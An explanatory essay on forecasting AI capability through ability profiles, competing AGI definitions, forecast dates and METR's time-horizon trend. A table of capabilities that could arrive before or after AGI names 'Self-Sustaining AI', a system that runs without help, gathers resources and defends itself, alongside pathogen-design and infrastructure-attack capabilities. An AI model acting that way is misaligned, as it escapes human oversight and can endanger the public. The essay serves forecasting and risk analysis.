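In a simplified example, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the question requires level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, since the system averages 2.25 and the question only 1.25.

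Predictions based on these ratings were better than those of programs that worked from the wording of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor. The best predictions came from a statistical model trained on the ratings, rather than from a direct comparison of levels. An average score is less informative than either method. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 79.8% on a school mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't show which problems it will fail.

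The scale for length accounts for a common way of making tests look harder, which is to put more steps in each question. If a system gets 95% of simple additions right and a question contains ten of them, it will get the whole question right only about 60% of the time. Someone who saw only the 60% might conclude that the system had trouble with addition, when it had just had more chances to make a mistake.

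The profiles also help show whether AI ability is a single quantity. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, whereas reasoning models did better at logic, learning and, to the researchers' surprise, understanding other minds. If different improvements raise different abilities, two models with the same average score can be good at different jobs.

Zhou and colleagues leave out processing speed and working memory, which they think are meaningful for people but reveal little about machines. Those two abilities make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. GPT-5 fell 43 points short of a full score, and 13 of those points were for these two abilities.

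A profile avoids the problem of choosing weights when the job is known, because the job determines which abilities matter. Judging how general a system is still requires weights, since the answer depends on which jobs count. The questions in this study also came from existing benchmarks, and answering one is very different from running a payroll department for a year. Burnell and colleagues say that their tests do not replace trying a system on the actual work.

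### Two dates for AGI

Forecasts of AGI depend on the same choices. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks when a single system will meet four conditions for "weakly general AI":

- It convinces judges that it is human in a text conversation, to the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- It gets at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to.
- It scores as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT.
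- It explores all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game, after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to do things like explain its answers. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028.

In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, reported that its experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050. Under its definition, AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Someone who gives that an 80% chance, and whose conditional median is 2050, thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

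The two dates are 22 years apart, but that doesn't show that the two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving. Imagine one forecaster who expects AI to overtake top professionals in a typical occupation in 2035. She thinks the dates for different occupations are independent and bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of six years. Her expected date for AGI depends on how many occupations the definition includes:

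| Occupations AI must master | Expected date of the last one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2035 |
| 4 | 2041 |
| 20 | 2046 |
| 100 | 2050 |

Her beliefs about progress are the same in every row. If a definition requires a system to master every occupation on a list, her date depends on the one that takes longest, and a longer list is likely to include one that takes longer still. Metaculus's four tasks are also much easier than most professions, which would make its date even earlier.

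The groups may disagree about progress as well. Researchers could check by asking the same people both questions, or by asking both groups about something with a single agreed meaning, such as the best score on a particular benchmark next year. If the gap disappears when everyone answers the same question, it came from different definitions.

Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ in more than how hard they are to meet. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts them by what their writers value. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, which requires a body. Other writers insist that a machine should think in a human way, not merely produce the right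 results.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that nobody can settle the choice of definition by technical means, because it depends on what people think is worth building. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions because the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being intelligent. Forecasters can still make progress if they state their definition, since evidence can show whether a system meets it.

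### Extending the software trend

METR's time horizon seems to avoid the problem of combining abilities because it measures tasks by how long they take people. A model with a horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The original tasks came from software and AI research and took people from one second to 16 hours. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019.

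METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons grew exponentially in domains beyond software too, but that their lengths were very different. In an early version of the comparison, the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter than those for software, science questions and mathematics contests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will probably range over several orders of magnitude.

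If another domain's horizon is shorter than software's but grows at the same rate, we can work out how long it will take to reach software's present level. A horizon 100 times shorter must double about 6.6 times, because 2^6.6 is roughly 100.

| Horizon compared with software | Doublings needed | Delay if each takes 196 days | Delay if each takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times shorter | 6.6 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
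| 1,000 times shorter | 10.0 | 5.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 10,000 times shorter | 13.3 | 7.1 years | 4.4 years |

The four-month column reflects METR's view that progress might have sped up to that rate in 2024. The delays are surprisingly short for such large differences, but they assume that both domains improve at the same rate. If the slower domain took twice as long to double, a factor of 100 would take 7.1 years instead of 3.6, and software would have moved much further ahead by then.

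There is a fair case for using one trend line. If abilities in different domains double at similar rates, a forecaster can extrapolate from software and add a delay for other domains. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, also predicts time horizons well. In *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, Reeves calls a single scale a simplification but thinks it is good enough to show that overall capability is rising.

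METR's trend line is less reliable than it looks, though. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 was at horizons of one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. Passing one more of them raises a model's success rate in that range by 7 percentage points, so a company that trained on similar tasks could move its model up the chart without improving it much at anything else. METR has since revised its tasks and found the same long-run doubling time, but it got that figure by combining new measurements with old ones for the earliest models.

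Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty when the tasks are of different kinds. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* cites a benchmark of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yet those systems could already find information in texts that most people would need days to read, so no single time horizon describes their performance on both kinds of task.

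A 50% success rate is also often too low to be useful. If a job requires five tasks in a row and a model has an even chance of completing each one, it will finish the job about 3% of the time. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do a full day of a professional's work. The human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new employee or outside contractor, who doesn't know the organisation, and most jobs don't divide neatly into well-defined tasks.

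The trend line is therefore a reasonable summary of how fast AI is improving at software, and it may be a rough guide to the rate of improvement in other domains. It can't show when a system will be able to do everything, because that depends on the domain where AI is furthest behind.

### Forecasting named capabilities

Some people would rather stop forecasting AGI. Easwaran, the philosopher who helped Reeves with his argument, says that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoid the term "AGI" because they accept that intelligence has many dimensions, and prefer to name the capabilities that worry them. Reeves agrees with this approach, even though he defends the single scale.

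Hendrycks and colleagues list several such capabilities alongside their AGI score, and say that some could arrive before AGI and others after it:

| Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Run indefinitely without help, get resources and defend itself |
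| Recursive AI | Do all of AI research and development without people, and produce much better AI |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones |

A forecast of Pandemic AI is more useful to a health ministry than a forecast of AGI. A system that can't hear music or remember last week's conversation could still help someone make a virus, so it would be a serious mistake to wait for it to reach 100% on a general intelligence score before acting. Forecasts of specific capabilities are also easier to check, provided the capabilities are precisely defined.

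Some of these definitions aren't precise enough yet. People could argue for years about whether a new AI is "markedly more advanced" than the last one, or whether a system does "almost all" tasks better than people. Replacement AI covers at least as many abilities as AGI, so the different name doesn't make it easier to forecast. A list of dangers can also leave out one that nobody thought of, and a general measure might give some warning of it. If abilities tend to rise together, a large jump in general scores is a reason to test for dangers that aren't on the list.

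Ability profiles could help forecasters here, because each capability requires specific levels of different abilities. Suppose a capability requires level 4 in reasoning and level 3 in memory. The best current system is at level 3 in reasoning, rising by one level a year, and level 1 in memory, rising by half a level a year. It will reach the required level in reasoning in one year and in memory in four, so the capability is four years away. A forecaster who used only the averages would see a system at level 2, gaining 0.75 levels a year towards a requirement of 3.5, and would predict the capability in two years.
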